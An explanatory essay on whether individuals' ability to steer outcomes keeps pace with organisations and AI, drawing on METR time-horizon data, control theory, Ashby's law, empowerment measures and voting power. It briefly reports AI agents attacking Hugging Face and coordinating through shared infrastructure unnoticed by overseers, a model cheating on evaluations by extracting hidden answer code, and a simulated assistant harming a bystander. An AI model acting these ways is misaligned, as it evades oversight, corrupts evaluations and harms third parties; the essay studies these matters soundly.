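# Is individual humans' capacity to steer outcomes keeping pace with organisations and automated systems?

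## The claim and what "keeping pace" means

Steering capacity is a person's ability to choose a goal, reliably change outcomes towards it, and change the goal later. Several writers on technology and politics argue that it is growing more slowly than the capability of the organisations and machines around each person. Organisational capability is what a firm, state or other organised body can get done with its people, money, rules and machines. Automated capability is what machines can do with little or no human involvement in each step. A tenant has steering capacity to the extent that she can get her boiler repaired, and can decide next week that she would rather have the windows done. If her landlord is a company with thousands of flats and software that sorts complaints, she is keeping pace if her means of getting a result have improved as much as the company's means of managing her.

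AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps without approval of each step, have made the question more pressing. They can work for the tenant as well as for the landlord. In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, Weyl, Evans and White set out the pessimistic view that AI systems are improving far faster than the institutions that should govern, absorb or understand them. They argue that once text, images and code cost almost nothing to produce, people's capacity to check the results becomes the scarce input. They add that AI can make states and large organisations far more capable while it lowers the cost of monitoring everyone else. They think the bad outcome is avoidable and argue for investment in institutions, but their essay contains little measurement.

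### Ogburn's lag and Anders's gap

The American sociologist William F. Ogburn named this worry "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922). He argued that tools and machines usually change before the laws and customs that have to adapt to them, sometimes long before. One of his examples was that factory machinery injured American workers for decades before the states introduced workmen's compensation.

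Günther Anders, a German philosopher writing after Hiroshima, saw a deeper problem. In *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956), he described a "Promethean gap" between what people can produce and what they can imagine or answer for. Ogburn's lag closes when the law catches up, but Anders gave no assurance that his gap would close, because new laws don't enlarge people's imagination.

In 2026 a contributor to War on the Rocks, an outlet on defence and strategy, applied Anders's idea to an incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had found shared infrastructure and used it to communicate with one another. OpenAI staff could have seen this traffic from May, but nobody understood it until a security alert in July. The contributor argues that the episode adds a difference in speed to Anders's gap, because machines coordinate at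 machine speed and institutions investigate afterwards. Investigators also see only what the laboratory chooses to share. Still, OpenAI did discover the behaviour, disclose it and let outsiders examine it. The two months it took to understand the traffic are a lag in Ogburn's sense. Calling the delay a gap in Anders's sense would require showing that better monitoring could not have shortened it.

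### Who is falling behind whom

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) treat certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside People, the State and Enterprises, because such systems already screen job applicants, decide on loans and execute trades with minimal human involvement. They base this classification on the systems' function and do not credit them with personhood.

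The claim about keeping pace can mean three things, depending on which of the four actors are compared. The first is that individuals are losing ground to organisations, as the sociologist James Coleman argued of corporate bodies long before today's AI. The second is that people are losing ground to machines, so that even those formally in charge of an automated system can no longer direct or check it. The third is that humanity as a whole, together with its governments and companies, is losing control of the systems it has built, including markets and bureaucracies, which is the fear behind the argument about gradual disempowerment.

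Any of these can be true while another is false. In mid-2026, as Weyl and colleagues recount, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours the company had disabled both models for every customer. In this case people clearly kept control over machines, since officials gave an order and the company shut the models off. But a customer who had built her work around one of the models would have lost access through a decision that two organisations made without her.

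The opposite combination is just as possible: individuals could catch up with organisations while humanity as a whole loses ground to its own systems. Cheap AI might make any private person a match for a corporation's legal department. But if all these well-equipped people and firms raced one another, as states do in an arms race, their combined efforts could produce a result that none of them chose and none could stop.

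The answer depends largely on whether AI systems are a separate party. If an AI system is always somebody's instrument, the contest between people and machines is largely the one between people and organisations, and whoever owns the machine has gained. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues counter that some systems now produce effects nobody can fully predict or attribute to a single human actor. That description fits the agents in the Hugging Face incident, whose coordination no operator seems to have specified. It fits loan-screening software less well, because a bank installs it to do what the bank wants.

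### The argument in premises

The case for a widening gap has three premises.

1. Organisational and automated capability is rising.
2. Time, attention, knowledge and formal authority limit what an individual can steer, so individual steering capacity rises more slowly.
3. The tools and institutions that extend or pool individual steering capacity do not make up the difference.

If all three hold, the gap between capability and steering capacity widens.

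The second premise, which concerns a person acting alone, looks strong because a day still has only 24 hours. Formal authority differs from the other items on the list because law and contract set its limits and could change them. A tenant with unlimited free time and an engineering degree still has no right to give orders to the landlord's staff.

Few people act wholly alone, however, so the argument depends mostly on the third premise. A lawyer, a trade union, a regulator, a search engine or an AI agent can each help a person do what they could not do unaided. Weyl and colleagues give historical cases that count against any general version of the premise. American trusts and political machines outgrew the institutions of the Gilded Age, and reformers responded with antitrust enforcement, direct election of senators, independent regulators and labour unions. Taiwan's civic technologists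 used Pol.is, a tool that maps clusters of opinion and finds statements supported across them, to move contested questions towards rough consensus. A defender of the premise can reply that catching up took too long. Weyl and colleagues say that industrialisation, electrification and the internet each required decades of deliberate investment in new institutions, and that much time may not be available now.

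Their Indian case is harder to place on either side. India Stack is a set of public digital services built on Aadhaar, a biometric identity system that covers more than 1.3 billion people. Through it, hundreds of millions of people without bank accounts gained access to financial services. But Aadhaar authentication failures also denied food rations and pensions to some of the poorest people. The state became more capable in both cases, while many people gained means and others lost them.

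### Difference, ratio and the missing unit

Even if we grant the premises, "the gap widens" can mean two incompatible things. Suppose capability and steering capacity grow as follows over some period.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 100 | 400 |
| Steering capacity | 50 | 220 |
| Difference | 50 | 180 |
| Steering as a share of capability | 50% | 55% |

Capability has quadrupled while steering capacity has grown 4.4 times from a lower start, so the difference between them has more than tripled even though steering capacity has risen as a proportion of capability. The argument's conclusion is therefore confirmed if the gap is measured as a difference, but refuted if it is measured as a ratio. The two measures would also take a long time to agree. If both quantities keep multiplying at these rates, the difference grows for six periods, from 50 to about 46,800, before it begins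 to shrink, and steering capacity overtakes capability only in the eighth.

The right comparison depends on what people fear. Subtraction suits cases in which each unsteered item does its own harm. If the 400 are decisions that a machine makes in a day and the 220 are those a person manages to check, then 180 go unchecked, up from 50, and the higher percentage checked does not help the people affected by those 180. An oversight gap, which is the oversight an activity needs minus the oversight it gets, is a difference of this kind. Division suits contests such as lawsuits and wage negotiations, where one side's means matter relative to the other's. For some purposes, the comparison with organisations doesn't matter. A person who has gone from 50 to 220 can do far more of what she wants than before, whatever the organisations around her can do, unless they want the same thing she does.

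The example also assumes that steering capacity and capability are measured in a common unit, which nobody has. If steering capacity is recorded in units a tenth of the size, the same history runs from 500 to 2,200, and steering leads capability by 400 at the start and 1,800 at the end. The change of unit alters the difference but not the growth factors, which are still 4 for capability and 4.4 for steering. Comparing growth factors therefore doesn't require a common unit, though it still requires scales on which twice the number means twice the quantity. Many test scores for AI systems support only a ranking. A model that scores 80 does better than one that scores 40, but it need not be twice as capable.

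The available measures of steering capacity for individuals differ in kind from those for organisations and automated systems. One might compare a company's revenue, or the length of the programming tasks a model can finish, with a voter's chance of swinging an election or the hours a customer needs to get a refund. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues distinguish economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power, and a person may well gain in one while losing in another. Someone with a good AI adviser knows more about her legal position than her parents knew about theirs, but she has no more authority to change it than they had.

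Researchers use proxies, measurable stand-ins for the capacity to steer outcomes, and these are much better for automated systems than for people. The best-known series on automated capability starts with models from 2019 and has had regular additions since. For people, researchers usually rely on surveys of how much control people feel they have, but that feeling can change without any change in what they can bring about. A low reading today also cannot establish a decline without an earlier baseline, since the tenant who has little power over her landlord may still have more than her grandmother had.

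### How fast automated capability is rising

That series comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, and is the main quantitative support for the first premise. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its central measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans typically take to do tasks that an AI model completes in 50% of attempts.

METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

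p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task in human time, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is h, the task length at which the formula gives one half. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the work is, and the agent usually finishes much sooner. Its chance of success can also vary from one two-hour task to another. METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

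GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes on the figures that METR (2026) published in January, when it enlarged its set of tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to the tracker in May 2026, reached at least 16 hours. The horizon therefore rose at least 270-fold, or eight doublings, in about three years. The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

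METR calls any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. Finding the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires many tasks that the model fails, and only five of the 228 tasks in the set are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Shorter estimates were already imprecise. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. He quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The 50% threshold also makes models look more capable than a stricter one would. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview at four hours at 80% success.

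*How do you measure an AI boom?*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to outdo one another's time horizons, and that investors study the chart for signs of where the boom is heading. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good guide to what it stood for once people aim at it. An AI model under test can also pursue the score on its own. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same agent set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted such runs, and METR endorsed neither figure.

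*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker where the work called for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For work that a program can mark, the first premise is therefore about as secure as an empirical claim in this field gets. It has less support for choosing what to work on, which is close to the goal-setting part of steering.

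### What a time horizon leaves out about organisations

The first premise also covers organisations, for which a time horizon is a poor guide. *Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, quotes METR's own statement that its tasks involve no other agents and seldom involve careful use of a scarce resource or penalties for mistakes. The tasks therefore leave out most of what makes an organisation hard to run. Lee adds that in real workplaces tasks depend on one another and the goal may change during the work. A firm that adopts a model with a 16-hour horizon could still have other delays, such as a three-week wait for a signature.

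The omission can also work the other way. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so the time horizon stays the same however many copies of a model someone can afford to run. Organisations can afford to run many. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* values the median researcher's daily use of the company's coding agents in October 2026 at $2,400 at list prices, and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000. A private person with access to the same model would have the same time horizon but a tiny fraction of the output.

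Data from inside companies are a closer measure of organisational capability than the benchmark, and they show more modest results. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks worth two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam calculates that the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time is about nine minutes inside Google and 16 at OpenAI, after he adjusts OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the discrepancy arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert in the particular field may need as little as a tenth of the time. Even a full tenfold adjustment leaves a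 factor of three or four. The dispute is over the size and speed of the gains, since OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks still doubled.

The most direct evidence that an organisation as a whole has sped up is METR's report of 5 November 2026 on Anthropic, for which four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. The scores of Anthropic's models on a composite of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones (2026)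 reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research.

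## What it means to be in control of an outcome

Much of the writing about people losing control to AI never defines control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe that "loss of control" usually refers to a failure to constrain the AI system itself. They start instead from what people want to achieve, such as a reliable supply of food. They define control as being able to set goals and reliably achieve them, where each goal must be plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion. A goal is a desired state of the world, or any one of a set of such states.

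Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun will rise whatever people do. A lottery winner does not control the draw either, because she could not win again at will. People can lose control without any AI gaining it. If litigants flood a court with AI-generated fake evidence, the court may lose its ability to reach sound verdicts even though no AI has taken over the judge's job.

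### Four requirements

Chin and colleagues distinguish the person or group that sets a goal from the system used to pursue it, which can include people, tools and routines. For the tenant with the broken boiler, the system might be a phone, the landlord's repairs line and the option of going to court. She needs four things to be in control.

To control an outcome, a person must be able to set goals and change them. A coma would remove this ability. Someone who applies only for jobs far beyond his qualifications gradually loses it, because long unemployment leaves him less able to pursue even modest goals. Sticking rigidly to a goal can be as harmful as having none. A tourist who refuses to change route when traffic is heavy on the way to the airport may miss the flight and lose the holiday.

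Controlling an outcome requires a working control loop, in which a person or system senses the situation, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses again. A bus company that plans routes from app data fails at sensing if elderly passengers don't use the app. A commander under surprise attack may have plenty of information and still fail to choose between the options. A doctor may choose the right antibiotic, but it may arrive after the infection has spread.

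To control an outcome, a system needs enough different responses to cope with whatever gets in the way, which is called requisite variety. An office that easily answers one freedom-of-information request may miss its legal deadline when a thousand arrive together. Only the responses the system will actually use count. If the owner has capped a heating system to save fuel, the room will get cold in a blizzard that the system could have handled at full power.

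Finally, the parts of the system must have sufficiently aligned goals. If a delivery driver steals his load, the company has lost control of the delivery, even though the driver still controls the truck. Incentives only partly solve this problem. If a company pays drivers a bonus for every parcel scanned at the right address, a driver may scan parcels there without delivering them.

These diagnoses overlap. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal could not cope with the cold, which is a lack of variety. But NASA was also under pressure to launch often, and that goal conflicted with launching safely. An analyst therefore can't assign each loss of control to just one of the four diagnoses and compare the totals.

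The theft shows that control depends on whose control we mean. It also depends on the level of the goal. Survivors of the Titanic lost their luggage and arrived late, but they achieved the more basic goals of staying alive and reaching America. We therefore have to name the person and the goal before we can say whether someone has lost control. One party's gain in control can also be another's loss. Chin and colleagues point out that a union gives drivers more options, while their managers may see it as a source of misalignment.

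Some theorists deny that anyone controls a society. Watson and Brezovec (2025), whom Chin and colleagues discuss, argue that outsiders can only "perturb" a political system, because the system responds by its own logic. Chin and colleagues answer that watching how a system behaves and shaping its conditions accordingly is a form of control if it reliably brings about what one wants. I see no conflict in principle between these positions, because how reliably this works has to be settled case by case.

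The definition has a more serious weakness when used to measure change over time. Chin and colleagues let the context and whoever sets the goal determine what counts as plausible and reliable. If a tenant has given up on repairs and now aims only to fill a hot-water bottle, she reliably achieves her goals. They treat giving up at the first failure as a loss of control, but a gradual lowering of ambition is harder to detect. A fair comparison between two dates would have to use the same goals at both.

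### Ashby's law

The idea of requisite variety comes from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. In Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), it takes the form of a game. A disturbance picks a row of a table, a regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. Suppose that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so that no single response deals with two disturbances in the same way. With r disturbances and c responses, the number of distinct outcomes must then be at least r/c. If we take logarithms, this becomes

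V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

where V is the logarithm of the number of possibilities. With 64 possible disturbances and eight responses, at least 64/8 = 8 distinct outcomes remain. In bits, which are logarithms to base 2, that is 6 − 3 = 3.

Each outcome appears at most once in each of the eight columns, so the regulator can produce it against at most eight of the 64 disturbances. If a housing officer has eight standard replies to 64 kinds of complaint, and only one result will satisfy the tenants, at least 56 kinds of complaint will end in some other result. She would need 64 replies to have any chance of satisfying everyone. Technology can supply more responses, but it can't change the inequality, which follows from how the table is arranged.

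The inequality sets only a minimum. A regulator may have many responses but still lack one that works. Ashby gives a table with five disturbances and four responses in which one desired outcome never appears, so no choice of response can produce it.

The minimum also falls when the surroundings absorb some disturbances. If each response can turn up to k disturbances into the same outcome, the minimum is r/(kc). With k = 4, the housing officer's eight outcomes become two. On the logarithmic scale, this buffering subtracts a further term, K = log k, from the right-hand side. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry by Heylighen and Joslyn in the encyclopaedia Principia Cybernetica Web, warns that a popular version of the law omits K and so wrongly implies that a regulator always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. A bacterium, for example, finds food and avoids poisons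 with only two actions, moving about at random more often or less often. An individual likewise needs fewer responses if laws and standards absorb disturbances before they reach her. If landlords must service boilers every year, a tenant has fewer breakdowns to fight about.

Ashby also applied the law to one person facing a large organisation. In one of his exercises, a general opposes an army of ten divisions, each with a variety of a million bits a day in its manoeuvres. Ten signallers each send him intelligence at 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at two bits a letter. That comes to 576,000 bits a day, under 6% of the enemy's ten million. The general can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for 12 hours, or 360,000 bits, so he cannot counter every manoeuvre himself. Ashby drew the same conclusion about dictators, and put Hitler's power to regulate Germany at "just 1 man-power", though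 he added that this remained to be tested.

That limit applies to disturbances a person handles herself. In the same chapter, Ashby shows that if a perfect regulator takes its target from someone else, that person has complete control of the outcome. A general with competent, obedient officers only needs to name the hill he wants, which takes very few bits. Limited time and attention therefore restrict what a person can handle herself much more than what she can delegate. When she delegates, her control depends on whether the others are competent and keep to her goal.

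### Empowerment in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure in 2005 that starts from the agent's actions. They called it empowerment, and it equals the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into its future surroundings:

E(s) = max I(A; S′)

Here s is the present state, A is the action and S′ is a later state. I(A; S′), the mutual information between A and S′, is the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state. The maximum is taken over every way of choosing among the actions. The measure therefore concerns potential influence, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment*, and an agent can have high empowerment without ever using it.

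*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that, without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. A passenger in a lift that serves four floors can reach four states, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With eight floors, it would be 3 bits.

Now suppose that each button takes the lift to the right floor nine times in ten, and otherwise to one of the other three floors at random. If she presses all four buttons equally often, our uncertainty about where she will end up is 2 bits. Knowing which button she pressed reduces it to about 0.63 bits. Her empowerment is the difference, 1.37 bits, roughly what a perfectly reliable lift with 2.6 floors would give her. She can still reach every floor, but less dependably. If the lift ignored the buttons and chose floors at random, her empowerment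 would be 0 bits.

Bits seem to be the common unit that comparisons between people, firms and machines have lacked. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) gives an upper limit of T log₂ |A| bits for a series of actions, where T is the number of actions in the period and |A| is the number of options for each. A person who makes ten choices among four buttons has at most 20 bits, while a machine that makes 10,000 such choices in the same time has up to 20,000. But a person's single action can also be a typed instruction, chosen from an enormous number of possible ones, which makes her limit high too. Her control then depends on how faithfully the AI agent or official who receives the instruction turns it into results.

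Empowerment also doesn't depend on what the person knows. If someone scrambles the labels in the lift, each button still leads reliably to one floor, so the passenger's empowerment is still 2 bits even though she can't tell which button to press. On Chin and colleagues' account, she lacks control until she has learned the new arrangement, because her decisions rest on false beliefs about the lift. The version that Salge, Glackin and Polani set out also counts only effects that reach the agent's own sensors, so paying for a well in a distant village adds nothing to a donor's empowerment if she never hears what became of it.

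### Assistants that aim to widen people's options

An AI assistant usually has to guess what its user wants, and does badly when it guesses wrong. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the assistant should instead increase the person's ability to control her surroundings, called empowerment, whatever her goal is. Exact empowerment takes too long to compute for real-time help in continuous environments, so the paper also introduces a substitute that is faster to compute. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) adapts the idea to coding assistants. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a sufficiently high probability, and then stop. It therefore writes the predictable boilerplate and leaves the design decisions to the programmer.

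Helping one person can reduce another's influence. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulates a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each tried to reach their own goals, and the assistant learned to help only the user. The paper compares the bystander's influence in this setting with its influence alongside an assistant that acted at random. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence, with 100 layouts in each row.

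| What the assistant could do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer and serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant had no hostile aim. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, which the assistant did not move because doing so would not help the user.

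Giving the assistant more power did not always leave the bystander worse off. The ability to freeze him did him great harm when the assistant served an inferred goal, probably because his movements got in the user's way. The assistant that calculated the user's empowerment had little reason to freeze him. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because its calculation already assumed that the bystander moved at random. If so, a different modelling assumption might have left him unprotected.

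They also trained an assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised his empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. As a result, the user reached fewer of her own goals.

We cannot infer from these rates how often real assistants will harm bystanders, because the rates count any loss, however small, and the simulated people never adapt. Yang and colleagues also use a variant called effective empowerment, which replaces the maximum with people's actual behaviour. A lift passenger who always goes to the third floor scores zero on this variant, even if every button works. The experiment does show that an assistant can help its user while harming someone nearby, which matters if most people will have one.

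Other researchers have tried to include everyone's power in the objective. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) combines power across people and over time, aiming to give an AI agent reasons to follow orders and avoid irreversible changes. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops a similar objective that takes account of what people know, what they expect others to do and how well they can reason. This would solve the problem of the scrambled lift. But the AI then needs a model of how people with different goals behave, and somebody has to decide how to weigh one person's power against another's.

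### Influence, luck, autonomy and the feeling of control

A person influences an outcome by making some difference to it. Suppose a tenant complains about a broken boiler. Her complaints always bring a tradesman, but the landlord's software picks a plumber, a painter or a locksmith at random. She influences whether somebody comes but has very little control over whether her boiler gets fixed.

Luck can let people succeed without control or make them fail despite having it. Someone who guesses a door code at the first attempt gets in without having controlled the lock. A commuter whose train is on time 95% of the time may arrive late today even though she had a reliable way of getting to work. A single result is therefore weak evidence of control, and we need repeated attempts or some knowledge of how the result came about.

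Autonomy concerns whether a person's goals are their own. A prisoner can have goals that are his own and no means of reaching them. The set-and-get account has more difficulty with someone who can reach his goals when those goals may not be his own. Chin and colleagues describe a man who watches extreme videos until he quits his job and joins an extremist group. They count the change as a failure if his new goals are unattainable or threaten higher ones. But if he reaches his new goals and no longer cares about the old ones, we have little reason under their definition to say he has lost anything. To say that the videos took away his control over his goals, we need a separate account of which influences on a person's goals are legitimate.

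Feeling in control is different from having control. Chin and colleagues cite the psychologist Ellen Skinner, who in 1996 distinguished objective control, subjective control and experiences of control. Ashby's work suggests why the feeling can mislead. A good regulator keeps disturbances from reaching the people it protects, so they may never learn that anything happened. In a well air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn, nobody can tell whether it is hot outside. The family of a skilled provider may go through hard times without noticing. People may therefore report a strong sense of control because somebody else is handling their problems.

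### Four test cases

| Case | Ability to set and get goals | Formal empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| A taxi passenger picks only the destination | Control of where she goes, not of the route | log₂ of the number of destinations the driver will accept |
| A minister's department would have acted the same way anyway | No control of this result | Positive if the department would have obeyed a different order, otherwise zero |
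| A lift button is wired to nothing | No control | Zero |
| A benevolent system supplies every want but never lets the person change the plan | No control, because she cannot reset the goal | Zero if nothing she does alters what happens |

A taxi passenger is like Ashby's controller with a good regulator. She chooses the destination, and the driver gets her there despite roadworks and red lights. If he is paid by the mile and takes the long way round, she still controls the destination but loses control of the fare. The driver also has a lot of empowerment over the same journey, because he could take the car almost anywhere. Adding the passenger's empowerment in bits to the driver's would count the same destinations twice. This also means empowerment isn't a fixed stock, so one person can gain it without another losing the same amount.

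In one version of the minister's case, the department would have followed a different order if she had given one. Her order made no difference this time, but she had the power to make a difference, which is what empowerment measures. In the other version, the officials would have done the same thing whatever she ordered, so she had no power over the matter. Under Chin and colleagues' rule about foregone conclusions, she did not control this particular result in either version. Her orders would perfectly match the department's actions in both, so an observer with a record of them could tell the versions apart only by finding occasions when she wanted something that the officials did not.

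The two definitions agree about the lift button. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes that capacity is zero when every action leads to the same next state. If the button is labelled as closing the doors, but they close after four seconds whether or not anyone presses it, a passenger who always presses it will always see them close and may well feel in control.

People differ more over the benevolent system than the two definitions do. It would get the top score on a measure of satisfaction. In Ashby's terms, the regulator works very well, but the controller, here the woman, can no longer tell it what to aim for. She may never notice as long as her wants stay the same. If she changes her mind, though, she will keep receiving what she used to want. Some people will think she has lost something even before then, because the decision is no longer hers, but that view rests on the value of autonomy,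 which neither definition measures.

### Options differ in value

Counting a person's options in bits can be a misleading measure of control, because the count doesn't reflect how much the choice matters or how good the options are. A customer choosing among 1,024 brands of toothpaste has 10 bits and a patient who can accept or refuse an operation has 1, but hardly anyone would say that the customer has more control over her life. If a tenant can choose among four decent flats and the landlord adds four without heating, her count rises from 2 bits to 3, but she is no better off.

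The number of bits also depends on how finely someone divides up the results. The lift serves four floors, but an engineer could distinguish hundreds of stopping positions. Two people's scores are comparable only if whoever calculates them uses the same divisions for both, so bits aren't automatically a common unit. Yang and colleagues add that exact calculation is intractable in high-dimensional environments, which would include almost any real workplace or housing market.

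There is still a good case for counting a person's options when nobody knows what they want. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, prove that, under certain assumptions and over a sufficiently long horizon, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the reward a person obtains, averaged over a range of possible goals. Because the bound is an average, it supports option counting as a policy towards people in general, but someone with unusual goals could still do badly.

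Weighting each option by its value to the person would require the assistant to know her goals, which Du and colleagues wanted to avoid. A score based on her best option would also be inadequate, because the benevolent system would pass again with one excellent plan and no alternatives. A better test of steering capacity, applied to the tenant, would record both how often she gets a repair within a week of asking and whether the landlord's staff switch from the boiler to the windows when she changes her mind.

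## How much one vote or voice can change a collective decision

A tenant who wants her boiler fixed has to deal with one landlord, but if she wants a law that makes every landlord fix boilers within a week, she needs a decision that involves millions of people. The standard measure of her power over such a decision is decisiveness, the probability that one person's choice changes the result. In an election between two candidates, her vote changes the result only if the other votes are tied or the two totals differ by one.

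### The chance of breaking a tie

Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, proposed this measure in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf reached it independently in 1965. *Voting power and Qualified Majority Voting with a "no vote" option* (2008) gives Penrose's definition: voting power is the probability that a single vote is decisive if everyone else votes at random. Suppose that n other people vote, that n is even, and that each of them tosses a fair coin. Their votes can fall in 2ⁿ equally likely ways. The number of ways that produce a tie is C(n, n/2), the number of ways to pick half the voters, so the chance of a tie is

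P = C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ

With four other voters, six of the 16 arrangements are ties, and P is 37.5%. For large n, *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) uses Stirling's approximation, which replaces k! with √(2πk)(k/e)ᵏ. Nearly everything then cancels and leaves

P ≈ √(2/(πn))

For a million other voters this is about 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250. An electorate four times as large only halves the chance.

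That figure is surprisingly high, and it depends on the coins being exactly fair. If each of the n voters instead has a 51% chance of choosing one candidate, the chance of a tie is multiplied by (4 × 0.51 × 0.49)^(n/2), which is 0.9996^(n/2). This hardly changes the chance of a tie in a small town, but reduces it almost to zero in a large city.

| Other voters | Each votes 50–50 | Each leans 51–49 |
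|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 48 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 930 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 190 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 10⁹⁰ |

The chance of a tie falls so sharply because the share of heads in a million independent coin tosses is almost always very close to its expected value. The standard deviation of the vote share is 0.05 percentage points, so a tie is 20 standard deviations away from an expected 51%.

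The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Casting the Decisive Vote* that the most optimistic and most pessimistic estimates in the literature both come from this model. Banzhaf put the narrow peak exactly on a tie. Jason Brennan put it at about 50.5% and got a 1 in 10^2,659 chance that one vote would decide an American presidential election. Both assumed that we know precisely how voters lean, which nobody does before an election. Brennan's version also rules out close results that have happened. In 1985, control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, with about 2.5 million voters, came down to a single vote in one province.

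### Closer to one in n

When the lean is uncertain, the chance of a tie among n voters is about f/n, where f is the probability density of the vote share at 50%. If a forecaster expects one candidate to get 51% of a million votes, with a standard error of three points, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 80,000. The table's last row has the same expected result but does not allow for error in the forecast.

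Ord also derives a minimum chance of an exact tie without a detailed forecast, assuming only that the probability distribution of the vote share has a single peak. On at least one side of a tie, the probability then never falls as results get closer to the tie. That side covers about n/2 possible results, and their combined probability is at least u, the underdog's chance of winning. The chance of a tie is lowest if this probability is spread evenly across those results, so it is at least 2u/n. The minimum is 1/n in an even race and 1/(5n) if the underdog has a 10% chance. Barnett (2020) gets a somewhat higher minimum by also assuming that an underdog who wins is more likely to win narrowly than by more than ten points.

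The minimum chance of casting a decisive vote is very low in places where one side is almost sure to win. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, notes that 15 to 20 million Californians vote for president and that the chance of a tie there is far below 1 in 20 million. This is consistent with Ord's formula, because the underdog in California has almost no chance of winning.

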